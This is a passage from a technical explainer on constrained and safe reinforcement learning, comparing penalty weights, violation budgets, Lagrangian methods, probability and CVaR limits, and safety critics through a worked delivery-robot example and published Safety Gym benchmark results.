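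Other authors reach compatible results in more general settings. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show that stationary rewards, which do not change with time, cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained ones. This result does not cover rewards whose penalty for violations changes during training, as in Lagrangian methods. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues aim to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than affirming or rejecting it outright.

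The result also depends on keeping the states unchanged. Suppose the designer treats ten deliveries as one episode, adds a count of violations to the state, and subtracts 2 points for every violation after the third. The robot then takes the short route exactly once per ten deliveries and earns 64 points, the same average as before, with one reward and no coin toss. This version is also easier to defend because, as Szepesvári notes, randomised decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation in applications such as autonomous driving.

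For many practical problems the gap is probably small. The workshop has only two routes, so changing the penalty moves $V$ straight from 3 to 0. A robot in Safety Gym can cut across the edge of a hazard by a little or a lot, so different penalties will lead to many different values of $V$. The main difficulty there is finding the right penalty without too many violations during the search.

### How do Lagrangian methods find the price?

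Lagrangian methods train the policy and the multiplier together. The basic update, in the notation of Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, with $V$ in place of their general cost and $d$ for the limit, is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while it stays below.

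The workshop example shows how this can go wrong. Let $\eta$ be 0.1, let the multiplier start at 0, and let the robot make 100 deliveries between updates, always taking the best route for the current multiplier. At first it takes the short route, with $V = 3$, and each update adds $0.1 \times 2.7 = 0.27$ to the multiplier. After five updates the multiplier is 1.35, just above 4/3, and the robot switches to the long route. By then it has committed 1,500 violations in 500 deliveries, ten times what the budget allows.

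On the long route $V$ is 0, so each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.03. One such update brings it to 1.32, and the robot returns to the short route. The next update raises it to 1.59, and the robot stays on the long route for nine rounds until the multiplier is back at 1.32. From then on, the robot spends one round in ten on the short route. Its average over a full cycle is exactly $V = 0.3$, but no single policy in the cycle has that value. If training stops during a short-route round, the finished policy has $V = 3$. The designer could avoid this by storing the policies from a whole cycle and picking one at random before each delivery.

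Szepesvári found such oscillations in a simulated problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy picks each action half the time. The policy settled at the right value when he updated it more slowly than the multiplier, but kept swinging between its two extremes when he reversed the speeds. He remarks that nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds update the multiplier more slowly. He had not seen a complete analysis of his own proposal, and he found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying even in such a simple problem.

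The scale of the reward still matters during training. If the designer doubles every reward in the workshop, the right multiplier is 8/3, and training takes ten updates instead of five to reach it. The robot commits 3,000 violations during those updates rather than 1,500, even though the best policy within the budget is the same. Like fixed penalties, basic Lagrangian methods therefore leave people at risk while the agent learns. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) notes that these methods put no bound on violations during training.

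Several algorithms try to adjust the weight on violations faster. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents PID Lagrangian methods, based on the controllers engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady. The basic update accumulates past excesses over the budget, and a PID method also reacts to the current excess and to how quickly the expected number of violations is changing. Achiam reports that this makes training considerably more stable, and he also studies ways to make the method insensitive to the scale of the reward. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a further penalty that acts only while the policy exceeds the budget. This correction is weaker where the expected number of violations is more sensitive to changes in the policy, so that the policy returns to the budget without overshooting. They prove that the added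 penalty leaves the candidate solutions of the constrained problem unchanged.

An earlier method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) by Achiam and others, recalculates its penalty at each update and keeps each change to the policy small. In theory, this limits how far any one update can exceed the budget. But the limit can be very loose in practice, because it contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, and leaves out errors in the estimated costs.

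### What happened in Safety Gym?

Ray and colleagues tested these ideas in the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain unsafe elements. They trained PPO and a similar algorithm, TRPO, without any information about violations. They also trained CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, all with the budget of 25 violations per episode. They ran each algorithm with three random seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with the Point and Car robots and 100 million with Doggo.

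To average over such different environments, they divided each result by PPO's result in the same environment. PPO therefore scores 1 on every measure, and the table omits it. "Violation" in their results means how far the finished policy exceeds the budget, again relative to PPO, so a policy within the budget scores 0.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate in training | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
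| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

The unconstrained algorithms earn high returns by acting unsafely, while the Lagrangian versions keep costs close to the budget but lose between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO falls in between on every measure. Ray and colleagues attribute its excess costs to approximation errors and note that the result contradicts the original tests of CPO, where it outperformed a Lagrangian method. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that none of the scores shows the best an algorithm can do.

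A violation score of 0.026 doesn't necessarily mean that a typical policy was over the budget. Policies under the budget score 0, so they can't offset those over it, and some random variation around the budget is enough to make the average positive.

The returns behind these averages differed widely between robots. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.348 of PPO's return with the Point robot, 0.373 with Car and 0.0 with Doggo, although PPO without a constraint learned to make Doggo walk. A Doggo that makes no progress enters few hazards, so its low violation score (0.021) is little evidence that it can walk safely. PPO-Lagrangian's return also varied with the density of unsafe elements, from 0.354 at level 1 to 0.126 at level 2.

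Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. By this rule the Lagrangian methods beat CPO, although CPO's return was more than twice theirs. An engineer who treated the budget of 25 violations as a rough guide rather than a limit might reasonably prefer CPO in some environments. With the Point robot, CPO matched PPO's return, and its excess over the budget was only 35 per cent of PPO's.

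### Do newer algorithms do better?

On Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, recent algorithms come much closer to the cost budget and still earn substantial returns. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine tasks, using a budget of 25 and five seeds. In five tasks a robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other four it must navigate around unsafe areas. Each cell below gives the return followed by the cost on a navigation task, averaged over the middle half of the results from late in training.

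| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.79 / 23.7 | 21.78 / 22.0 | 22.58 / 26.9 |
| CarGoal | 27.11 / 24.0 | 27.70 / 26.8 | 26.67 / 27.4 |
| PointButton | 10.15 / 24.4 | 9.05 / 24.1 | 7.02 / 25.0 |
| CarButton | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.52 / 25.8 | 0.85 / 33.3 |

CSPO stays within the limit on all four tasks and uses between 94 and 98 per cent of it. It succeeds largely by coming close to the limit without exceeding it, which is what the constrained problem rewards. A designer who wants far fewer violations than the limit permits has to lower the limit rather than rely on a better algorithm. On some of the speed tasks, however, CSPO did stay far below the limit, with a cost of 7.1 for the hopping robot and 4.8 for the swimming one.

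The other methods did worse on navigation. C-TRPO, a 2025 relative of CPO that is meant to restrict each update to safe policies, exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. The PID version of PPO had a return of only 6.36 on PointGoal, against 21.78 for plain PPO-Lagrangian. This doesn't match the gains Achiam reported, though the difference may come from tuning. The comparison also comes from CSPO's designers.

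Keswani and colleagues adjust the multiplier using the average cost of the worst recent episodes instead of all episodes, so it rises sooner. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks they tried, while each of the five methods they compared it with exceeded the limit on at least one. On CarGoal, higher returns came with higher costs. SL-SAC earned a return of 22.16 with a cost of 10.07, a PID version of SAC earned 23.94 with a cost of 21.52, and a PID version of TD3 earned 32.21 with a cost of 56.21, more than twice the limit.

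Results for the older methods vary between studies. *SteinGate* (2026), which also used Safety-Gymnasium, found that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit for long periods, and that CPO stayed close to it or above. On a separate set of environments, *CRAX* (2026) found that PPO-Lagrangian was the safest of its baseline algorithms and the only one to meet every cost limit at the two harder levels. It is therefore hard to predict whether a method will stay within a cost limit without knowing the environment and the settings.

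There is also some progress with Doggo. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports low rates of episodes that violate the constraint on four Goal tasks, one of which uses Doggo. On that task, its algorithm had a higher return and a lower violation rate than FRI, a recent competitor.

### Is it wrong to allow a trade?

For some hazards, the designer wants this trade. Suppose the zone in the workshop is a patch of rough floor, and each step on it causes 1 point's worth of tyre wear. A penalty weight of 1 then equals the damage per step. The short route is worth 7 points after wear and the long route 6, so the robot should always take the short route. A budget of 0.3 would make it take the long route in nine deliveries out of ten, losing an average of 0.9 points per delivery. A fixed penalty is better than a budget when the designer knows the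 harm in the same units as the reward.

When the hazard is to people, the better argument for allowing a trade is that some risk is often unavoidable. Suppose that in one out of 100 deliveries on the long route, a wheel slips and the robot slides into the zone for one step. The long route then has $V = 0.01$, and only leaving the robot parked would bring $V$ to 0. A budget of 0.01 permits the long route and makes explicit how much risk the owner accepts to get the deliveries made.

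Keswani and colleagues met this problem in a driving simulator with randomly generated roads and traffic. Each collision or departure from the road counted as one violation, and the limit was 0.1 violations per episode. Every algorithm they tested ended above the limit, which they attribute to randomness in the traffic that no driver could avoid. This doesn't prove that no policy could have met the limit, since a car that never pulled out into traffic might well have done so. But such a car would be useless, so anyone who wants it to drive has to accept some risk and decide how much.

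A budget makes that decision easier to discuss than a penalty weight does. Before the robot moves, the owner can tell the people at the machine that it may commit three violations per ten deliveries on average. They could not interpret a penalty weight of 1.2 without knowing the rewards and the trained agent's behaviour. The budget does not settle whether the risk is fair, because the owner gains the time and the people at the machine bear the danger. If they refuse, as they may well do, the owner can use the multiplier to find how many points would be lost by going from 0.3 violations per delivery to none, which in this workshop is 0.4.

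## Which formulations rule the trade out, and what do they cost?

Suppose the people at the machine refuse the trade, and the owner wants a rule under which no gain in reward can justify a violation. A violation budget of zero achieves this, but it can leave the robot with no permitted way to deliver anything. Very large penalties, limits on the violation probability and limits on the worst episodes are easier to satisfy, but each still allows some violations in exchange for reward.

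### Very large penalties

A large enough penalty weight makes every episode with a violation score below every episode without one. Let $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest returns an episode can have before the penalty. An episode with at least one violation scores at most $G_{\max} - H$, and a clean episode scores at least $G_{\min}$, so the condition is

$$H > G_{\max} - G_{\min}.$$

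In the workshop, the highest return is 10, on the short route. If an episode lasts at most 14 steps, the lowest return is −14, for a robot that stays parked and loses a point per step, so any weight above 24 meets the condition. Discounting makes the condition much harder to meet. If the agent discounts penalties along with rewards at a factor of 0.99, the penalty for a violation at the last of 1,000 steps shrinks so much that $H$ must exceed about 2.3 million times the range of the single-step reward.

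The condition ranks individual episodes, but the agent chooses between policies by their average scores. Suppose $H$ is 100, well above 24, and the robot finds a shortcut that saves 4 points but takes it into the zone for one step with probability $p$. The shortcut is worth $10 - 100p$ on average and the long route is worth 6, so the agent takes the shortcut whenever $p$ is below 4 per cent. At 3 per cent it commits about 30 violations per 1,000 deliveries. Those 30 deliveries score −90 each, far below any clean one, but the other 970 score 10 each, so the average is 7, still above the long route's 6.

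Raising the weight $H$ to 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.04 per cent but does not remove it. If there are finitely many states and actions, and at least one policy has no violations, a large enough weight rules out every policy that risks a violation. To find that weight, the designer has to know the smallest nonzero risk that any policy could take. For a shortcut that saves 4 points at a risk of one in a million, the weight has to exceed 4 million.

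Weights of this size can also keep the agent from doing its task. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* warns that strong safety incentives can produce policies that are safe only because they never reach the goal. In the drone experiments of *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a standard algorithm with penalties for approaching and hitting obstacles still sacrificed safety for return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. A penalty worked well for a squatting humanoid robot, but only at the right weight, which depended heavily on the task.

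### A violation budget of zero

The hazard indicator is never negative, so its expected sum can be 0 only if violations have probability zero. This makes $V = 0$ a much simpler requirement than a positive budget. The number of violations in an episode doesn't matter, because even one is ruled out. Discounting doesn't change the requirement, because the discounted sum is 0 in exactly the same cases. In the workshop, only the long route meets this requirement. The robot earns 6 points by taking it, and would still take it no matter how many points the shortcut saved.

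Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for this choice. They accept positive budgets for "soft" costs such as wear or battery use, but say that no catastrophic failure is acceptable in a system that works near people. They also object that a positive budget confuses the designer's goal with a setting that makes the algorithm run well. When they gave existing algorithms a cost limit of 15 instead of 0, the algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, again with a clear loss of safety.

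Wagner and colleagues' proposal covers only the finished policy. They assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm, so the earlier workshop robot's 600 training violations would not count.

#### How SB-TRPO approaches zero

An untrained agent usually has many violations, and an algorithm has to reduce them without destroying the agent's ability to do its task. CPO keeps each policy change small, and when no policy that close to the current one satisfies the limit, the update aims only to reduce violations. With a limit of zero, such updates can take up much of the training.

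Wagner and colleagues show the harm in a problem with two decisions. The agent first chooses whether to enter a second state. There, one action can incur a cost, and another, safe action earns the reward. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. To reduce the cost as fast as possible, CPO also makes entry less likely, and it never makes entry more likely again. If the agent starts by entering half the time, it ends with at most half of the best possible return.

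SB-TRPO demands only part of the possible reduction. Let $V_k$ be the expected number of violations under the current policy and $V_{\text{low}}$ the lowest value that any policy within reach of one update can achieve. The next policy has to satisfy

$$V_{k+1} \le V_k - \beta\,(V_k - V_{\text{low}}),$$

where the *safety bias* $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Among the policies that satisfy this, the algorithm picks the one with the highest return. If $V_k$ is 10, $V_{\text{low}}$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.75, the next policy may have at most 7 violations on average, which leaves some freedom to improve the return. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives CPO's behaviour.

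For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that this rule reduces the cost to the lowest achievable level. If $\beta$ is below 1, the return also approaches the best available at that level. The proof assumes exact calculations. The practical algorithm estimates one step that would raise the return and another that would lower the cost, then takes a weighted average of the two.

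They tested it on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each, against ten other algorithms that also had a cost limit of 0. The results below are for some of the algorithms on the most crowded level of the Goal task with the Point robot.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
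| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

SB-TRPO offers the most useful compromise here. The designer asked for no violations, but about a third of episodes contained them, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. C-TRPO was safer but made no progress on the task. SB-TRPO did much better where the hazard was easier to avoid. Almost every episode was free of violations with a hopping robot under a speed limit, as were 99 per cent of episodes on a task where a car drives in circles.

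Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect all the algorithms, and recommend further safeguards once the robot is in use. They also varied $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9. Higher values gave safer policies with lower returns, and the tradeoff was nearly linear. In theory, any $\beta$ below 1 eventually leads to the same result, but over a training run of realistic length, $\beta$ works much like another penalty on violations.

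### What if every route carries some risk?

Suppose again that a wheel slips on one long-route delivery in 100, which gives the long route $V = 0.01$. The short route still has $V = 3$. A robot that takes the short route in a share $q$ of its deliveries has

$$V = 0.01\,(1 - q) + 3q,$$

which is never below 0.01. No mixture of the two routes satisfies $V = 0$, so the problem has no solution. If the robot is also allowed to stay parked, parking is the only policy that satisfies the constraint, with a return of −14. The constraint treats a slip once in 100 deliveries and a drive through the zone on every delivery as equally unacceptable, so it gives no reason to prefer the long route.

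The robot's behavior then depends on the algorithm. Wagner and colleagues point out that under a limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. With the step size of 0.1 from the earlier example, the robot switches to the long route after five updates, and each later update adds 0.001 to the multiplier. Parking becomes the better choice when the multiplier reaches 2,000, because the long route earns 20 points more than parking but has 0.01 expected violations. That takes about two million updates. If training stops before then, the robot uses the long route, which is probably what the owner wants but breaks the stated rule.

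The idealised version of SB-TRPO handles this more sensibly, since it minimises violations first and maximises reward second, even when the minimum is above zero. The robot takes the long route every time if it has to deliver, and stays parked if that is an option. This ordering still rules out the trade, because no amount of reward makes up for any additional risk, so the robot would take an enormous detour to reduce the chance of a slip from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent.

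Randomness in the policy has a similar effect to slipping wheels. The policies in the SB-TRPO experiments draw their actions from a normal distribution, so even a very sharp swerve has a tiny probability. If such a swerve can take the robot into a hazard, $V$ is above 0.

### Limits on the violation probability

If some risk is unavoidable, the designer can require that at most a share $\delta$ of episodes contain a violation. Tangri and Calliess cite Geibel and Wysotzki as an early example of this approach. Geibel and Wysotzki's episodes ended at the first error state, so the expected sum of costs equaled the probability of a violation.

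When the episode continues after a violation, the designer has to reproduce this effect. A cost that is 1 at the first violation and 0 at all later ones would do it, but whether a violation is the first depends on the past, while costs in a Markov decision process may depend only on the present. The designer can add a flag $f_t$ to the state, which is 0 at the start and stays at 1 once a violation has occurred. The cost at step $t$ is then

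$$c_t = h(s_t)\,(1 - f_t),$$

where $f_t$ records violations before step $t$. The expected sum of these costs is the violation probability. Alternatively, the designer can replace the hazard set with an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave once it has entered. The last state of the episode then shows whether a violation occurred.

Both devices have side effects. With a flag, only the first violation in an episode counts toward the limit. Suppose an episode is the 140-step shift from the earlier example and $\delta$ is 0.1. The robot may then drive through the zone on all 14 deliveries in one shift out of ten, committing 42 violations each time, and still satisfy the limit.

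An absorbing state prevents this but can make a violation worthwhile, because the robot stops losing points once it enters the zone. Suppose the safe route to a distant shelf takes 30 steps, so that a delivery returns $20 - 30 = -10$. Driving into the zone on the fifth step returns −5. With $\delta = 0.1$, the robot would do this on purpose in one episode out of ten.

#### The simpler limit on $V$

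Many algorithms avoid both devices by requiring $V \le \delta$ instead. This is sufficient because $V$ is never below the violation probability, but it is stricter than necessary and so reduces the return. With $\delta = 0.1$ and no slipping wheels, the probability limit allows the short route in 10 per cent of deliveries, which gives $V = 0.3$ and an average return of 6.4. The limit on $V$ requires $3q \le 0.1$, so the robot may take the short route in only one delivery out of 30, and the average return is about 6.13.

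Chen and colleagues prove how large this loss can be if the policy can represent any behaviour. Let $R_p$ be the best return under the probability limit, $R_V$ the best return under the limit on $V$, $\lambda$ the Lagrange multiplier for the latter, and $n$ the number of states in an episode. In this notation their bound is

$$R_V \le R_p \le R_V + \lambda\,\delta\,(n - 1).$$

In the workshop, $\lambda$ is 4/3. If every episode has 14 states, with the short route padded by waiting at the shelf without penalty, the bound places $R_p$ between 6.13 and 7.87, and the true value is 6.4. The upper end is high because it allows for violations that fill the entire episode, whereas crossing the zone takes three steps. When $\delta$ is 0, the two limits coincide because both forbid all violations.

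Chen and colleagues describe the gap for long episodes as roughly the permitted probability times the multiplier. This gap depends on episode length because their multiplier applies to the average share of safe steps. Their multiplier therefore equals $n\lambda$ here, which increases with the length of the episode.

#### Why robots learn with the simpler limit

An algorithm that improves a policy step by step must calculate how a small change in the policy affects the constrained quantity. Standard formulas give this for sums of costs. Chen and colleagues derived what they believe to be the first explicit formula for the violation probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends such formulas to any quantity that depends on the whole episode, but its robots learned with a limit on summed costs because constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning.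 The paper suggests that the signal may be too sparse. An agent that reduces its violations from 300 per episode to 200 has improved by the measure $V$, but its violation probability is still 1.

The robots were a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. For walking, the safe set required the humanoid to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high and limited how far it could lean. The humanoid also had to keep its balance over its feet. At each update, the algorithm searches among changes that should keep the policy within its limit for the one closest to the change that would most improve the reward. Its costs fall as the robot moves away from the edge of the safe set, so the robot did not learn from a purely binary signal.

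The walking humanoid had far fewer episodes with violations than one trained with PPO alone, and eventually earned a similar reward. When squatting, it was safer than robots trained with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. It earned a higher reward than the CPO robot and about the same as the PPO-Lagrangian robot. The drone avoided approaching obstacles in real flight without further training.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* also proves that, if training starts from a safe policy, later policies are unlikely to exceed the limit by more than a margin set by estimation errors. Its experiments don't meet all the conditions of the proof, such as the required number of trial runs per update. They are good evidence that the method works on physical robots, but they don't establish that a chosen value of $\delta$ holds for those robots.

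#### Giving up on purpose

A probability limit also lets the agent choose which episodes will fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on the probability that a whole run is safe, which control engineers call *joint chance constraints*. In its smallest example, a controller chooses once between an option that uses no energy and is certain to be unsafe, and one that uses one unit and is safe half the time. If the probability of a safe run must be at least 25 per cent, the policy that uses the least energy picks each option half the time. It uses half a unit on average and is safe in a quarter of runs, compared with half of runs if it always picked the second option.

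Schmid and colleagues argue that the energy used in failed runs is often irrelevant. For example, an airliner's fuel savings don't matter if it crashes. They therefore minimise energy only over safe runs. If the method ignored only failed runs, a controller could improve its score by turning high-energy runs into failures. So the method also lets the controller disregard safe runs that use too much energy, provided that enough lower-energy ones remain to satisfy the limit. To do this, the controller has to track the energy used so far as well as a safety flag.

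They compared both versions on a simulated delivery robot that had to have a 0.6 probability of reaching a target without touching obstacles. In a layout with a narrow gap between the obstacles, the robot with the standard controller used 16.23 units of energy in successful runs and 0.68 in failed ones, because it often stayed near the start. Under the new objective, it used 14.31 units in successful runs and 6.75 in failed ones. It took the risky gap, and its failures came from real attempts to reach the target.

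In this test, a robot that doesn't move counts as unsafe because it misses its target, although it hasn't hit anyone. The new controller is therefore better at making deliveries, but people near the gap might prefer the old one. In the workshop, a designer would do better to count missed deliveries and zone entries separately, so that the robot can't use its allowance for one on the other.

### Limits on the worst episodes

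A designer who worries about long stays in the hazard set can limit the average number of violations in the worst share $\varepsilon$ of episodes. This average is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). Tangri and Calliess give a standard formula for it, which for the number of violations $N$ in an episode reads

$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon} = \min_{\eta}\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{N - \eta,\, 0\}\big]\right).$$

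At the best value of $\eta$, only the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceed $\eta$, apart from ties, and the second term adds their average excess.

This measure separates the earlier steady and erratic policies, which both had $V = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the CVaR is 1 for the steady policy and 10 for the erratic one. In every 100 episodes, the erratic policy's worst ten consist of one with 100 violations and nine with none. A limit of 5 therefore permits the steady policy and forbids the erratic one. This suits the motor that can withstand brief heat, but it is the wrong choice if a single violation wrecks the robot.

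When fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes contain violations, the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ includes all of those episodes, and the CVaR is $V/\varepsilon$. Limiting the CVaR to $d$ then has the same effect as reducing the violation budget from $d$ to $\varepsilon d$. The agent can still trade violations for reward, but only within this smaller budget. If the workshop robot may average 0.3 violations in its worst tenth of deliveries, it can take the short route in 1 per cent of all deliveries, for a return of 6.04.

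SL-SAC, the 2026 algorithm by Keswani and colleagues, uses this measure both to adjust its multiplier and to choose actions. It learns to predict the distribution of future costs and penalises actions according to the predicted worst cases. Because the multiplier depends on actual episodes, an overoptimistic prediction can't keep the penalty low. On a speed-limit task with a four-legged robot, SL-SAC had a return of 3,104 and an average cost of 3.57, compared with 2,846 and 10.60 for WCSAC, which also limits the worst cases. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ gave lower average costs at similar returns. With $\varepsilon = 1$, which amounts to limiting the ordinary average, costs often exceeded the limit. However, the paper's main comparison reports average costs, so it doesn't directly show how much the worst episodes improved.

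Tangri and Calliess measured how often an episode's total cost exceeded 100 on a version of the PointGoal task. They required that this happen in at most 2 per cent of episodes, and trained each algorithm with 30 seeds. Over the second half of training, an algorithm that limits the CVaR exceeded that cost in 1.5 per cent of episodes, with a return of 6.4. A version of CPO that limits the probability directly exceeded it in 6 per cent, with a return of 12.1, and unconstrained PPO in 51 per cent, with a return of 69. The CVaR method therefore met the 2 per cent limit, but its return was about nine tenths lower than PPO's.

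Their own algorithm, Canary, uses only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the total cost. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a quantity lies far above its mean, whatever its distribution. For a cost limit $\ell$ and a permitted share $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \le \ell.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean must be seven standard deviations below the limit. Canary was therefore more cautious on PointGoal, where its cost exceeded 100 in 1.1 per cent of episodes and its return was 4.0.

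The rule is cautious because estimates of rare events are noisy. If 2 per cent of episodes are bad, a batch of 100 contains about two of them, so an algorithm that learns only from bad episodes has little data. Canary learns from every episode with a cost above zero, which helps when small costs are common, as with battery use. With a binary hazard, only episodes with violations have a cost, so this advantage disappears as the agent becomes safe.

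The table compares the formulations on the two-route example without slipping wheels.

| Formulation | What it forbids | What it permits | What it requires | Best average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight of 100 | Risks that gain less than 100 points per expected violation | Any risk that gains more, such as a 3% chance of one violation for 4 points | A weight fixed before training | 6 |
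| $V = 0$ | Any positive chance of a violation | Only policies without risk, however low their return | A policy without risk that is also useful | 6 |
| Violation probability of at most 0.1 | Violations in more than one episode out of ten | Any number of violations in that one episode | A flag or an absorbing state, and learning from a sparse signal | 6.4 |
| $V \le 0.1$ | More than one violation per ten episodes on average | One violation in every tenth episode, or rarer and longer stays | A sum of costs, which standard algorithms can handle | 6.13 |
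| Average of at most 0.3 violations in the worst tenth of episodes | Frequent violations, and long stays unless they are very rare | Three violations in one episode out of 100 | Enough episodes to estimate the worst cases | 6.04 |

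## How can an agent learn to avoid a hazard that it sees only as 0 or 1?

All of these formulations assume that the agent can find out where the hazard set is. This is difficult because the hazard indicator is 0 everywhere outside the set. The workshop robot records the same 0 one step away from the zone as it does at the far wall. It records a 1 only when it is inside, so without other information it has to commit violations to learn how to avoid them. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* that this defeats the purpose, since the agent must visit unsafe states many times before it can estimate danger well.

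Early violations can also make an agent too cautious to explore. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a small grid-shaped island, where stepping into the water ended the episode with a penalty. They picked one of four maps at random for each episode so that the agent could not memorise a route. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, came to expect low returns everywhere, even on dry land far from the water, and ended up moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. When Mani and colleagues added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. Both agents faced the same penalty, so the first had enough reason to avoid the water but could not tell which squares were risky.

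### Close to a hazard, or past saving?

Grbic and Risi want an agent to recognise when it is near a hazard, so that it can suppress risky exploratory moves there. But they define the hazard neighbourhood as every state from which the agent could reach the hazard set, and this covers almost all of their test environment, just as it covers the workshop's whole floor. The agent can move up to 0.1 units along each axis per step, and the four goals lie 0.45 units from the start along each axis, so it can get from one goal to the opposite one in nine of an episode's 20 steps. Even if the neighbourhood included only states from which the agent could reach a hazard within one episode, it would contain nearly every position, so knowing that it was in the neighbourhood would not help the agent decide when to be careful.

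With a limit of one step, the workshop robot's neighbourhood shrinks to the spots right next to the zone. If the robot's movements are partly random, a useful definition of the neighbourhood also needs a minimum probability of reaching the zone. Otherwise, if a motor fault could throw the robot several metres once in a billion steps, even a one-step neighbourhood would include much of the floor.

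Grbic and Risi's agent has eight range-finders that measure how close the edge of a hazard is. The penalty is all or nothing, but the agent can use these distances to detect a hazard before reaching it, so their experiment does not test learning from the indicator alone.

A different set of states determines whether the agent can still escape. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, call a state *doomed* if a violation will follow whatever the agent does, and *persistently safe* if some policy can avoid violations forever. Their example of a doomed state is a car one metre from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The supercritical states that Hans and colleagues defined for their gas turbine are similar, but a state is supercritical even if disaster is only possible, whatever the agent does.

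Suppose the workshop robot has momentum and can reduce its speed by only one spot per step. If it is moving at three spots per step, it will cover two more spots in the next step and one in the step after that before it stops. If only two free spots remain between it and the zone, it is doomed. At a speed of one, it could stop immediately, so the same position would be persistently safe. Both states are in the hazard neighbourhood, but only the first is one the robot had to brake earlier to avoid.

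### A safety critic on a five-state corridor

An agent can turn the indicator into an early warning by learning a *safety critic*, a function that estimates the chance of a later violation after a given action in a given state. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in the hazard set now or will enter it later, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. If $s$ is in the hazard set, this probability is 1. If not, any violation has to come from the next state $s'$ onwards, so the probability is the average of $F^{\pi}(s',a')$ over the possible next states and actions. Together, the two cases give

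$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = h(s) + \big(1 - h(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

Without the factor $1 - h(s)$, the same recursion would give the expected number of violations. The factor stops the count at the first violation, so the result is a probability.

In a corridor with five positions, position 1 is the hazard and position 5 is the shelf, where the episode ends. An untrained robot moves left or right with equal probability at each step. We can calculate its risk by hand by starting with 0 everywhere and updating all positions together, using the values from the previous round. Each entry in the table is the average over the two moves.

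| Round | Position 1 (hazard) | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 (shelf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Final values | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The warning spreads by one position per round until the risk falls steadily with distance from the hazard, a gradient that nobody had to design. But the calculation depends on the 1 at position 1, and a robot that has never been there has no record of it.

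The risk values also depend on the policy. At position 2, moving left has a risk of 1 and moving right a risk of 0.5, because a robot that chooses its later moves by coin toss may well end up in the hazard. If the designer bans every action with a risk above 0.4, no action is left at position 2. If the robot instead always moves right after its next step, the only dangerous action outside the hazard is moving left at position 2, so it can still move right. A critic trained on a poor policy therefore overestimates the risk under a better one, and the agent has to update the critic as its policy improves.

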